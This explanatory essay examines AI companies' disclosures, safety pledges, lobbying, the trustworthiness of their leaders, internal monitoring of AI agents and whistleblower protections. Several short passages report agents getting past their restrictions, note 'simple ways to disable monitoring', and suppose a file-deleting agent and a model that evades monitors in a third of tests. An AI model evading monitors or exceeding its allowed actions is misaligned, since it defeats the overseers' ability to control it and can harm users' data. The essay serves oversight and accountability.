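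Meta disclosed selectively when it released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025. It promoted the model with a high ranking on LMArena, a public leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The ranked version was tuned for conversation and differed from the one Meta released for download. Meta's announcement did describe the ranked version as an experimental chat version, but LMArena's operators said Meta should have made the difference clearer. The downloadable version later ranked far lower.

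Meta disclosed that training Llama 4 produced an estimated 1,999 tons of greenhouse gases, based on the electricity grids it used. It also gave a second total of zero, reasoning that it matches its electricity use with renewable energy. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* found that ten of the 13 developers, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, published none of the key environmental information about building their models.

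xAI published a draft safety framework in February 2025, promised a final version within three months, and produced it in August. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute later found that the framework named nobody with authority to make decisions and had no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a decision about release. They called the thresholds "effectively non-binding".

xAI has been quicker to explain Grok's public failures. In May 2025, after Grok kept raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, the company blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions and promised to publish those instructions in future. When Grok praised Hitler in July, xAI apologised, printed the lines it held responsible and said they had been active for 16 hours. Users had already seen the offensive posts, so xAI volunteered only the cause. That was still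 useful, because outsiders could compare the faulty instructions with later ones. The explanation in May was weaker. It did not say who had made the change or why one person was able to.

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to commit the company to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind its models. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, replaced binding commitments of this kind with recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not commit to following alone. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that, according to the safety index's reviewers, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause.

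A serious argument for the change is that if one careful company stops while its competitors carry on, the least careful may end up in front. Anthropic also made the change openly. But the same argument applied when Anthropic made the promise, and the company had received credit for that promise since 2023. Anyone who joined or trusted Anthropic because of the promise had relied on something the company could withdraw by publishing a new version.

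Anthropic has been unusually frank about how little its staff supervise its own AI agents. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects the company's statements. Automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. Anthropic also disclosed that it had not extensively tested the human part of the review, and that there were "simple ways to disable monitoring".

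### What companies say about regulation and what they lobby for

Companies that lobby the US federal government must report each quarter how much they spent and which bills they discussed, but not which side they took. Their public positions on particular bills are therefore more informative. Three state bills make good tests: California's SB 1047, a 2024 safety bill that the governor vetoed; SB 53, the transparency law that California passed a year later; and SB 315, a 2026 Illinois bill that requires independent audits. The table draws on evidence that the Future of Life Institute assembled.

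| Company | What its leaders have said | Political record |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei warns of catastrophic risks and has defended states' power to set safety standards | Cautiously supported SB 1047 after raising concerns; endorsed SB 53 and SB 315; gave $20 million to a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards |
| OpenAI | Sam Altman urged senators in 2023 to require licences and outside audits, but in 2025 called a need for government approval "disastrous" | Opposed SB 1047; endorsed SB 315; its president co-founded a political fund that opposes "burdensome regulation" |
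| Google | Demis Hassabis said the world must take AI's risks as seriously as climate change | Opposed SB 1047; industry groups that represent it opposed SB 53 and SB 315 |
| Meta | Its former head of global affairs, Nick Clegg, likened fears of extreme risk to a "moral panic" | Lobbied against SB 1047 and for weaker European rules; an industry group it belongs to opposed SB 315 |
| xAI | Elon Musk told jurors in 2026 that AI "could kill us all" | Musk supported SB 1047; the company took no public position on SB 53 or SB 315 |

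OpenAI's record is the hardest to reconcile with what its leaders have said. Altman asked for outside audits in 2023, and a year later OpenAI objected to similar third-party evaluations in SB 1047. The company could answer that it wanted national rules rather than a different law in each state, as it told California's governor in a 2025 letter. That letter shows how hard it can be to establish a company's position. The safety index's reviewers counted OpenAI as an opponent of SB 53, but the evidence sheet they used recorded "no public stance". The letter asked the state to align with federal and global standards instead of adding its own requirements, which looks like polite opposition.

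Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, founded the political fund Leading the Future with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The fund has raised more than $125 million and had spent almost $16 million by May 2026. It opposes rules such as mandatory safety testing before release. Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, says the company does not directly fund any such groups. That can be accurate and still omit what matters most to a legislator, which is what the company's second most prominent executive is funding.

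Google's case is less clear, because much of the evidence concerns industry groups. A company can oppose a bill through such a group without opposing it in its own name, but a group may also take a position that some members dislike. The reviewers contrasted Hassabis's warnings with Google's conduct, which they called "largely uncooperative on policy". Hassabis may have been sincere. He ran a laboratory inside a much larger company, and other people may have decided what Google lobbied for.

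Meta's lobbying has mostly matched its public scepticism, and Anthropic's has mostly matched its warnings. But a company can lobby consistently and still be serving its own interests. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, argues that some large companies exaggerate extreme risks to obtain rules that would shut out smaller competitors. Mensch has an interest too, since Mistral came last in the safety index. Still, rules modelled on Anthropic's existing practices would cost Anthropic less than they would cost its rivals, so legislators have reason to check its proposals as carefully as anyone else's.

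### What no index measures

All three comparisons depend on what companies choose to publish or answer. They cannot show what an executive knew when approving a release. They also do not measure whether a company delivered resources it had promised its own teams, such as the computing power OpenAI pledged to its Superalignment safety team in 2023.

The fastest-growing gap in disclosure is about the work companies give to their own AI agents. Pistillo and colleagues at the safety organisation Apollo Research describe agents that write code, run experiments and check one another's work inside the companies. Model cards don't cover this work because they describe single models. The Future of Life Institute asks companies about their internal use of AI and grades them on how they monitor it, but it has no indicator for the share of research that agents carry out or direct.

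Anthropic and OpenAI have voluntarily disclosed some figures, but in different units. Anthropic reports that agents led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that an agent completed most of a task from a general request while people supervised and approved the result. OpenAI reports that its research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday.

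These figures cannot show which company has given AI agents more control. Suppose one company runs thousands of agents on routine checks while people choose every experiment, and another runs only a few agents but lets them decide what to study. The first would report far more agent labour, even though the second gave its agents more control. Based on public evidence, people still make the most important decisions, such as whether to release a model.

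Pistillo and colleagues therefore want governments to set common measures. One is a list of the decisions that each company reserves for people, with a report of any that an agent made anyway. Another is a test in which a company plants flaws in its agents' work and counts how many get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. If the monitors caught 90 of 100 planted flaws and people caught four more, the company would report a miss rate of 6%. American airport authorities test baggage screeners similarly, by showing fake images of weapons on their X-ray screens.

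They also propose measuring how long people take to stop an agent that misbehaves. OpenAI has published these times for one incident. Its monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the company shut down the run two and a half hours after that.

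## What can a track record show about a leader's trustworthiness?

A board or regulator deciding whether to believe a particular executive needs evidence about that person, and most of it comes from what the person has said and done before. A company's ranking gives them little help with this decision.

In *The quest for trustworthiness* (2009), the British philosopher Onora O'Neill asks how patients, citizens and customers can judge experts who have more power and knowledge than they do. She puts trustworthiness before trust, explaining in a talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, that trust is only a response and that people have to judge trustworthiness. REF, a British assessment of university research, quotes her advice to look for "competence, honesty and reliability in the relevant matters".

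A leader can lack honesty, competence or reliability without lacking the other two. Suppose Hale, the chief executive of the company with the file-tidying agent, tells her board that the agent is ready to sell. After the launch it deletes customers' files, as it had in three of a hundred tests. If Hale knew the results and hid them, she was dishonest. If she read them and thought three failures were too few to matter, she was honest but not competent to judge the risk. If she promised to have the fault fixed before the launch and forgot, she was unreliable. The customers lose their files in each case, but the board should respond differently. It might dismiss a dishonest executive, get technical advice for an incompetent one, and give an unreliable one deadlines and a deputy who keeps track of them.

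Trustworthiness "in the relevant matters" is also harder to infer from a record in other matters. If Hale has given investors accurate figures for ten years, that is good evidence that her next accounts will be accurate. It is weaker evidence that she will be honest with the board when a safety test threatens a launch, because she may never have faced that temptation.

### How much a complaint should change a judgement

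Suppose a former colleague now accuses Hale of habitually deceiving people. To see how much this should count, imagine 1,000 chief executives, of whom 200 are habitual deceivers. A former colleague complains about 60% of the deceivers, and about 20% of the honest executives because of misunderstandings and grudges. These figures are invented. The important one is the ratio between the two rates, which makes a deceiver three times as likely as an honest executive to attract a complaint.

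| What the board has heard | Deceivers | Others | Chance that Hale is a deceiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| One complaint | 120 | 160 | 120 ÷ 280 = 43% |
| A second, independent complaint | 72 | 32 | 72 ÷ 104 = 69% |
| A second complaint that repeats the first | 120 | 160 | 43% |

One complaint more than doubles the probability that Hale is dishonest, to 43%, but she is still more likely to be honest than not. A second complaint from a colleague who had separate dealings with her raises it to 69%. If the second colleague is only repeating the first one's story, the board has learned nothing new and the figure stays at 43%. Many real cases fall between these two, because colleagues see some of the same events and talk to one another.

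Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who have both complained about Sam Altman, sat on the same board, so their accounts of what the board was told overlap. Mira Murati's charge about a skipped safety review is more useful as separate evidence because it concerns a conversation she had herself.

The result also depends on the share of chief executives assumed to be habitual deceivers, and nobody knows the true share. A board that assumed only 5% would, after two independent complaints, put the probability that its own chief executive is one at 32%. Reasonable people can therefore hear the same testimony and disagree about the person.

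### Who chose the witnesses

The table assumes that the board hears from colleagues roughly at random. In a lawsuit, an opponent chooses the colleagues, as Elon Musk's lawyers did with Murati, Toner and Ilya Sutskever. The lawyers also used criticism from earlier in Altman's career, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

Suppose Hale's opponent can approach ten former colleagues and needs only one who will complain. If Hale is honest, each has a 20% chance of complaining, so the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If she is a deceiver, the chance is almost 100%. If the board learns only that the opponent found somebody, it should raise its estimate of the probability that she is a deceiver from 20% to about 22%.

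Colleagues who do not complain also provide evidence. If two of the ten accuse Hale and the other eight, asked the same question, have no complaint, the probability that she is a deceiver falls below 1%. At least four of the ten would have to complain to raise it above the original 20%. This calculation holds only if the colleagues who do not complain are free to speak. OpenAI's old exit agreements, under which former staff could lose their equity for criticizing the company, made their silence much less informative.

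How witnesses were chosen matters less when someone can check their testimony. Even if an opponent chose a witness because she is hostile to the leader, the board can read any dated message she produces.

A rival's motives also weaken a complaint, because they make the rival more likely to accuse even an honest executive. If a competitor would accuse 60% of deceivers but also 40% of honest executives, an accusation is only 1.5 times as likely when it is true as when it is false, and it raises the probability that Hale is a deceiver from 20% to 27%. Musk is one such competitor, and Altman made a counter-charge against him in court, testifying that Musk had wanted control of OpenAI, and for that control to pass to his children after his death. Shivon Zilis had a motive to favour Musk. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reports that she kept her romantic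 ties to him secret from Altman and Greg Brockman while she was advising OpenAI's leaders, which also bears on her own candour.

Praise from loyal employees should be discounted in the same way. Employees who own shares in a company lose money if its chief executive is disgraced, so many would defend a deceiver. If they would praise 90% of honest executives and 75% of deceivers, one employee's praise lowers the probability that Hale is a deceiver only from 20% to about 17%. Testimony deserves more weight when it goes against the speaker's own interest, as Sutskever's did, given his large stake in OpenAI.

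### What research on executives has found

Economists and accounting scholars have looked for general signs that an executive is hiding something. They have studied listed companies more than others, partly because these companies' managers answer analysts' questions in recorded quarterly calls.

Gow, Larcker and Zakolyukina (2021), in *Non‐Answers During Conference Calls*, measured how often managers fail to answer questions. They trained their method on nearly 1,800 responses that managers of American listed companies gave between 2003 and 2016, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *What Executives Are Really Saying When They Dodge Questions*. About 11% of questions drew a non-answer, so an executive who fails to answer one question in nine is about average. The rate was stable over time and similar across industries. Analysts were more likely to get a non-answer when their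 question was complex or negative in tone, or when it asked for more detail.

An executive who dodges a question isn't necessarily being deceitful. In an earlier version of the paper, Gow, Larcker and Zakolyukina (2019) found that companies disclosed less when competition was stronger and more when they were about to raise capital. Both patterns look like commercial calculation, and the second is a reason to be wary of judging AI executives by how open they are just before a share sale.

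Wöbbeking's *Analysis of earnings calls* describes a later German study of 1.2 million answers, which found that a company's share price fell shortly after its executives dodged questions or gave muddled replies. The underlying paper, *Let me get back to you* (2022), identified 1,364 three-word phrases that signal a non-answer and linked such replies to greater expected swings in the share price. This supports the idea that non-answers contain information, but the study measured investors' reactions, not whether the executives had anything to hide.

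In *Detecting Deceptive Discussions in Conference Calls*, Larcker and Zakolyukina (2012) built models to detect deception from executives' language. They labelled a call deceptive if the company later had to make a serious correction to its accounts. The sample was nearly 30,000 transcripts from 2003 to 2007, according to the consultancy Temin and Company. Executives on calls labelled deceptive referred more often to general knowledge and used fewer words of moderate positive emotion. On calls not used to build them, the models beat a random guess by 6% to 16%.

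The study in *Linguistic Deception Detection* is careful, but its results are of little use as evidence against an individual. A linguist who examined an early version called it "a terrific piece of work". That version put accuracy at between 50% and 65%. If 100 of 2,000 calls were deceptive, software with 65% accuracy would flag 65 of them and also 665 of the 1,900 truthful calls, so about nine in ten flagged calls would be truthful. The study's labels are also imperfect, because an executive who lied and was never found out counts as truthful.

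Conduct outside work is a little more informative, at least about fraud. Davidson, Dey and Smith (2015), in *Executives' “off-the-job” behavior, corporate culture, and financial reporting risk*, found that chief executives and chief financial officers with a legal record were more likely to commit fraud. They found no such link for executives who owned luxury goods, but chief executives with expensive tastes tended to run companies with looser controls. This matters because they were also interested in honest accounting errors, as they explain in an earlier summary of the research (2014).

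Auditors seem to reason similarly. The American Accounting Association's *Do Auditors View Off-the-Clock Misbehavior by Company Leadership as a Signal* reports that they treat personal misconduct by executives and directors as a sign of risk and adjust their work to match. This shows how auditors use such information, but it is not a second test of whether the information predicts fraud.

Even if a legal record were strongly linked to fraud, most executives suspected of fraud because of one would not have committed it. If one executive in a hundred commits fraud and a legal record triples the risk, 97 of every hundred executives with a record still commit none. Such findings can help an auditor decide where to look first, but they are a poor basis for calling anyone a liar. None of these studies examined what executives disclose about AI safety.

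### Auditing one promise

A leader's promises are better evidence of trustworthiness than their mannerisms, because an outsider can compare what the leader promised with what happened. That comparison requires the promise's exact wording, its deadline, evidence of whether it was kept, and the company's reply. OpenAI's best-known safety promise shows how hard it can be to get all four.

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI systems much cleverer than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date" (computing power, mostly specialised chips) to this problem over the next four years, until July 2027.

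The announcement is less clear about who would receive the computing power. It first presents the new team and the 20% as one effort, but later OpenAI calls the team its "chief basic research bet" and says it expects many teams to contribute. OpenAI also separates this research from its existing work on the safety of current products such as ChatGPT.

Ten months later OpenAI disbanded the team, which had about 25 members. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who all said it never received anything close to 20%. They said leaders routinely rejected the team's requests for extra chips. Leike, who had just resigned, wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Five sources told Kahn the shortage grew worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, while another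 said it had existed from the start. All of Kahn's sources were anonymous, some because they feared for their jobs or shares, and OpenAI did not respond to his requests for comment.

This is fairly strong evidence about the team, since the sources agree on the main point and Leike confirmed part of it on the record. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI broke its promise, because one source said OpenAI had never explained how to count the 20%. If OpenAI had secured, say, 100,000 chips by July 2023, it might have meant 20,000 chips in each of the four years, 5,000 chips a year, or only 1,000 or 2,000 a year at first, with most of the total in the final year. On the last reading, OpenAI could provide almost no compute until July 2026 and still be on schedule.

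In July 2024, five senators sent OpenAI a letter, published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz, asking what it was doing to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to safety research and, if it was not doing so, what the real percentage was. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would continue to uphold the promise, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). He added that OpenAI had always intended the resources for safety work throughout the company, not for one team. Altman repeated this the next day in a post that NDTV reproduced.

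| Statement | 20% of what | For what | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement, July 2023 | Computing power secured by that date | Controlling AI much cleverer than people | July 2027 |
| Kwon's letter, July 2024 | Computing power OpenAI "had secured" | AI safety in any part of the company | Over several years |
| Altman's post, August 2024 | "The computing resources" | Safety in any part of the company | Not stated |

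Kwon was right that the original announcement did not reserve the whole 20% for one team. But he and Altman widened the purpose so that safety work on current products, which the announcement had treated as separate, could count towards the total. Neither acknowledged a change or said how much OpenAI had spent.

Altman's wording also makes the promise sound bigger. If OpenAI had 100,000 chips when it made the promise and a million later, a fifth of the original stock would be 20,000 chips, while a fifth of the later stock would be 200,000. He introduced his post as a restatement of what the company had said the previous July, so he may have just been shortening it, but a reader who had not seen the original would think OpenAI had promised more than it did.

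In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimated that monitoring its models adds roughly 20% to the computing power it uses to run them. This figure is unrelated to the 20% in the 2023 pledge, and the post gives no figure for alignment research.

OpenAI still has until July 2027, so it is too early to say that it has broken the promise as written. I would still count the episode against the company's reliability, because it gave the team it had advertised much less computing power than readers would have expected and then described the promise in looser terms. OpenAI could settle whether it kept the promise by publishing how much computing power it had in July 2023, how much of that it has since used for the original problem, and how it calculated those figures.

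The episode shows less about Altman personally. Kahn's sources said that Bob McGrew, then vice-president of research, told the team about the refusals, and that Murati was among those who made the decisions. Neither replied to Kahn. Murati, who later testified about Altman's honesty and is one of the main witnesses against him, may therefore share responsibility for the pledge's poor start.

The same method works for newer promises. In September 2026, Altman pledged to match Anthropic by giving outside evaluators employee-like access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the agreements OpenAI signed in November but argued that they fall short of that pledge.

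### Kept, revised, dropped or impossible to check

Promises can end in several ways, and they bear differently on honesty and reliability.

| Outcome | Example | What it suggests about the leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | OpenAI's nonprofit foundation appointed a director who does not sit on the company's board, as it had agreed to do within a year | Reliable, at least where someone can enforce the promise |
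| Openly revised | Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it would no longer commit to pausing on its own | Less reliable, but honest about it |
| Quietly dropped | "Safely" disappeared from the mission statement in OpenAI's tax filings | Less reliable, and less than candid |
| Never checkable | Companies promised the White House that they would empower their trust and safety teams | Very little |

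The foundation made its promise in October 2025, in an agreement with California's attorney general, and appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical campaign website, objects that OpenAI met the minimum requirement but missed its intent. Both sides can still agree on whether the foundation kept its promise, because the agreement specified an action and a deadline.

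The change to the mission statement is less clear-cut than it first appears. In its tax form for 2022, OpenAI described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity", unconstrained by a need to make money. In the form for 2024, filed in late 2025, the mission became "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", according to The Fletcher School. Fortune (2026) reported that Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability, was the first to notice the change. But OpenAI had used very similar wording in public for years, and Kwon used it in his letter to the senators, so the company may only have updated its tax form to match. If OpenAI had announced the change and briefly explained it, outsiders would not have had to guess the reason.

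Leaders who change a promise should say so openly, which is much better than staying silent, but those who change several promises shortly before they become burdensome to keep deserve less trust when they make the next one.

### The White House and Seoul commitments

One promise can be unrepresentative, so it helps to look at many companies that promised the same things. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on subjects including safety testing, security and public reporting. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned these into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each company had kept its commitments.

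The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Meta scored 67% and Apple, which signed last, scored 13%. xAI did not sign. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, and eleven scored zero on this commitment. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but its scores for individual companies fit the lower figure.

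A company could score zero on a commitment it had kept, because the researchers counted only what companies had published about themselves, and most of the commitments did not require them to publish anything. The study is therefore better evidence of whether outsiders can check the promises than of whether companies kept them.

A point does not prove good conduct either. Several companies got the point for labelling AI-made images and sound because they do not make models that produce them. Meta earned its point for protecting children by partnering with two child-safety organisations. The researchers gave credit for such steps even if a company's other behaviour contradicted them, and they excluded leaked documents and press reports. Under those rules, Meta would have kept the point even if its guidance on "sensual" chats with children had leaked before the cutoff.

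OpenAI scored highest, but one of the five points it missed bears on the Superalignment promise. That point, for empowering trust and safety teams, required evidence that the company gave such a team adequate resources or authority. Only Google and the smaller developer Inflection earned it. The two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of the 480 decisions, often because the commitments were so vague, so a difference of a few points between companies means little.

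Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show success and suggest that companies report on their progress after six months. They also point out that nobody knows how much the companies would have done without making any promises.

The commitments that companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 are easier to check in one respect, because the signatories promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025, and anyone can see whether and when they did. xAI had only a draft by then. Publication alone doesn't show that a framework is good. No study has scored compliance with the Seoul commitments as Wang and colleagues did for the White House ones, but Stelling and colleagues' assessment of published frameworks comes close. Its low scores suggest that many companies published the promised document without committing themselves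 to much.

### Does structure matter more than character?

Some critics, including *OpenAI Report Card*, think it is a mistake to dwell on whether particular leaders are honest. Nine of the 11 directors of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation also sit on the board of the company it controls, so the same people have to protect the mission and raise the company's value. The site argues that "it was never realistic" to expect the mission to come first under this arrangement. If that is right, replacing Altman with someone more candid would change little.

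Much of the evidence fits this argument, since companies under similar pressures behaved fairly similarly. Agents at several companies got past their restrictions, although very different people run those companies. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and built a reputation for caution, yet Anthropic also gave up its promise to pause even if others didn't. The White House scores range from 13% to 83% across all 16 companies, but only from 67% to 83% among the six largest developers in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association.

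Commercial pressure may also explain the Superalignment team's shortage of chips. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified at the Musk trial that the mission would be hard to achieve without the kind of work such teams did. Under cross-examination, she acknowledged that OpenAI needed computing power to develop commercial products, according to Piedmont Exedra. Any chief executive would have had to choose between using computing power for that work and using it for products.

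But a leader's character still matters. OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss its chief executive in 2023 and used it, complaining that it could not rely on what he told it. No arrangement of board seats solves that problem by itself. Leaders also shape the structures meant to restrain them by choosing who reports to whom and which warnings reach the directors. Davidson and colleagues' finding about chief executives with expensive tastes suggests that a leader's personal traits may do damage through those structures.

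O'Neill's work warns against relying on formal accountability systems alone. In her talk, she observes that institutions have spent decades building these systems to make trustworthiness easier to judge, and she doubts that many of them have worked. Even when a company completes all the required paperwork, outsiders may still be unable to tell whether its chief executive is honest.

How much a leader's character matters depends partly on who is evaluating them. A board about to appoint Hale has to decide whether to believe her, so two independent complaints should weigh heavily. A regulator that depends on her company's safety tests should ask for the raw results whether there is a 69% or a 5% chance that she is a deceiver.

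## Can employees and outside evaluators report what executives leave out?

A regulator can ask for raw test results only if it knows they exist. Employees often know because they ran the tests, and outside evaluators may know too if the company has given them access. But employees rely on the company for their pay and shares, and evaluators rely on it for access, so what they can safely report depends on how the company can retaliate.

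### OpenAI's exit agreements

Technology companies pay staff partly in equity, a share in the company's value that vests, or becomes the employee's own, in stages over several years. Many also offer departing employees severance pay in return for a promise not to criticise the company. Employees who want to remain free to speak can turn down the severance pay.

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI required departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, which also forbade them to mention that it existed. Those who refused could lose all their vested equity, which they had already earned. A termination letter that Vox published a few days later gave them 60 days to sign.

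An engineer with $100,000 in savings and $1.5 million in vested equity would have put about 94% of her wealth at risk by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, whereas turning down ordinary severance might cost her three months' salary. Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign when he left in 2024, said the equity he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

OpenAI could also threaten critics less openly, by excluding them from share sales. Its shares were not publicly traded, so staff could turn equity into cash mainly at sales the company organised, and its documents let it decide who could take part. An excluded critic might hold valuable shares for years without being able to sell them. The secrecy clause helps explain why outsiders learned of the terms so late, since only someone who had refused to sign could safely describe them.

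Altman said that he had not known about the provision but should have, and his claim not to have known is hard to verify. Vox found that in April 2023 he had signed the founding documents of the company that held the equity, which included clauses giving OpenAI wide power to take it back. His signature shows that he had the chance to learn of the terms, but he may not have read them, since chief executives sign many documents that lawyers give them. Jason Kwon's position is more awkward, because Vox reported that he had signed a termination letter that stated the condition in plain language. Kwon told colleagues that his team had noticed the problem about a month earlier, and he took the blame for how long it had lasted.

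Within days of the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It also released most of them from their promise not to criticise the company, except where the company had made the same promise in return. That summer, Altman said OpenAI had removed the clauses in May, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*.

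The change let people express opinions but did not end their duty of confidentiality. A former engineer could now say that OpenAI was careless about testing, but she still could not publish the test results that led her to think so.

### The employees' letter of June 2024

Two weeks later, on 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter about this problem, which Time covered in *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public* (Burga, 2024). They wrote that AI companies hold substantial private information about the risks of their systems and have only weak obligations to share it. They also wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections were not enough, because these cover illegal conduct and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

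They asked companies to stop enforcing promises not to criticise, and to set up an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. They also asked for a culture in which staff could criticise openly. Their most contentious request was that companies not punish staff for making confidential information about risks public if other channels had failed.

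A company could fairly object to that last request because an engineer may be wrong about the risk, or right about the risk but wrong about which details a competitor could use, and nobody can withdraw a document once it is public. To address this, the letter treated publication as a last resort and acknowledged that trade secrets deserve protection. OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was needed and that it already had an anonymous hotline.

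The letter identified no particular hidden danger, so it is weak evidence that one existed. It is stronger evidence that employees were afraid to speak openly, because all four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names, even though the company had dropped its threat to their equity two weeks earlier.

### Three dismissals in 2026

The fear returned in the autumn of 2026, when OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three worked on safety or on making models follow human intentions. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for the outside inquiry by METR and Redwood Research. Koch and two fellow campaigners for whistleblowers point out that the dismissals came two days after Greg Brockman signed the White House accord, in which companies promised to work with independent evaluators.

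Neither side disputes those facts. OpenAI says the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It told NPR that they had done so more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluation group, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. In an internal memo that the company released, an unnamed research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

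The three say these reasons were a pretext. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He says he never shared the company's intellectual property. Korbak says OpenAI blamed the way he communicated with METR, gave no details and put nothing in writing. Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She says she still had access from an earlier task because the IT department never removed it, and that she reported the mistake within minutes.

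Later press reports said OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had set messages to disappear in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood (Constantin, 2026, *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers*). Both sides could use this detail, because an employee leaking secrets would want the messages to disappear, but many people who work on security use that setting for everything. If nobody kept copies, the best evidence of what the researchers told Greenblatt no longer exists.

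OpenAI probably has other evidence. Outsiders have not seen the wording of the policies, the dates of the alleged breaches or a description of the information involved. Access logs could confirm or refute Wang's story about the email. Records of how OpenAI treated others who broke the same rules would also help, because an employer that dismisses only the critics among them is probably punishing criticism. Employers have ordinary reasons to keep such records private, including a possible lawsuit and the privacy of the people dismissed. But Balesni publicly invited OpenAI to put any specific concerns to the three in writing, which weakens the privacy argument.

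Based on what is public, I would neither call the dismissals retaliation nor accept OpenAI's account. The timing proves little, since an internal investigation may well have begun before Brockman signed anything.

The effect on colleagues is the same whoever is right. An engineer who has seen three people lose their jobs after working with outsiders, and who cannot find out which rule they broke, cannot tell which conversations are safe, so the easiest course is to have fewer of them.

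On 29 October, twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman about the dismissals. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies, and asked Altman to promise not to dismiss employees who share safety information. A promise would help less than a law, because Altman would decide what counts as keeping it.

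### What whistleblower law protects

California's SB 53 has protected some whistleblowers at AI companies since January 2026. The European Union relies on a general 2019 whistleblower directive, which has covered breaches of its AI Act since August 2026. US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with bipartisan support. It went to a Senate committee and does not appear to have become law.

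| | SB 53 | EU directive | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Staff, contractors, job applicants, former staff and people who help them to report | Employees and contractors |
| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Breaches of EU law in listed fields | Breaches of federal law, security weaknesses, or a failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger |
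| To whom | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate | An internal channel or a public authority, and in some cases the public | Regulators, the US attorney general, Congress or a manager |
| Main remedies | A lawsuit, a temporary court order and legal fees | Set by each country, with the employer having to justify its treatment of the employee | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |

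SB 53 protects a narrow group of people who report a narrow set of dangers. A safety researcher qualifies, but a salesperson who overhears that a dangerous model is about to ship probably does not, and neither does a contractor. The law defines a "catastrophic risk" as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The agent that deletes office files falls far below that threshold, so an employee who reported the deletions would need protection from another law, such as California's general law protecting people who report suspected illegality.

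Within those limits, the protection is fairly strong. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the employee who made a report monthly updates, and pass reports to officers and directors every quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director, the company must not send it to that person. Such a channel might have carried the May and June 2026 warnings at OpenAI to someone with the power to stop the tests.

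Suppose Osei, a safety engineer at a California developer, finds that a new model gets past the company's monitors in a third of tests. Executives decide to keep using it internally, which no law forbids. Osei describes the tests to an evaluator from an outside nonprofit, and the company fires him for it.

SB 53 covers his kind of job, and the danger he reports need not be illegal if he has reasonable cause to think it specific, substantial and catastrophic. A company would dispute that the danger was specific, since a poor test result is some distance from a disaster. But his claim would probably fail anyway, because the law does not list outside evaluators among the people he may tell. If he had taken the same results to the state attorney general, he would have had a good case.

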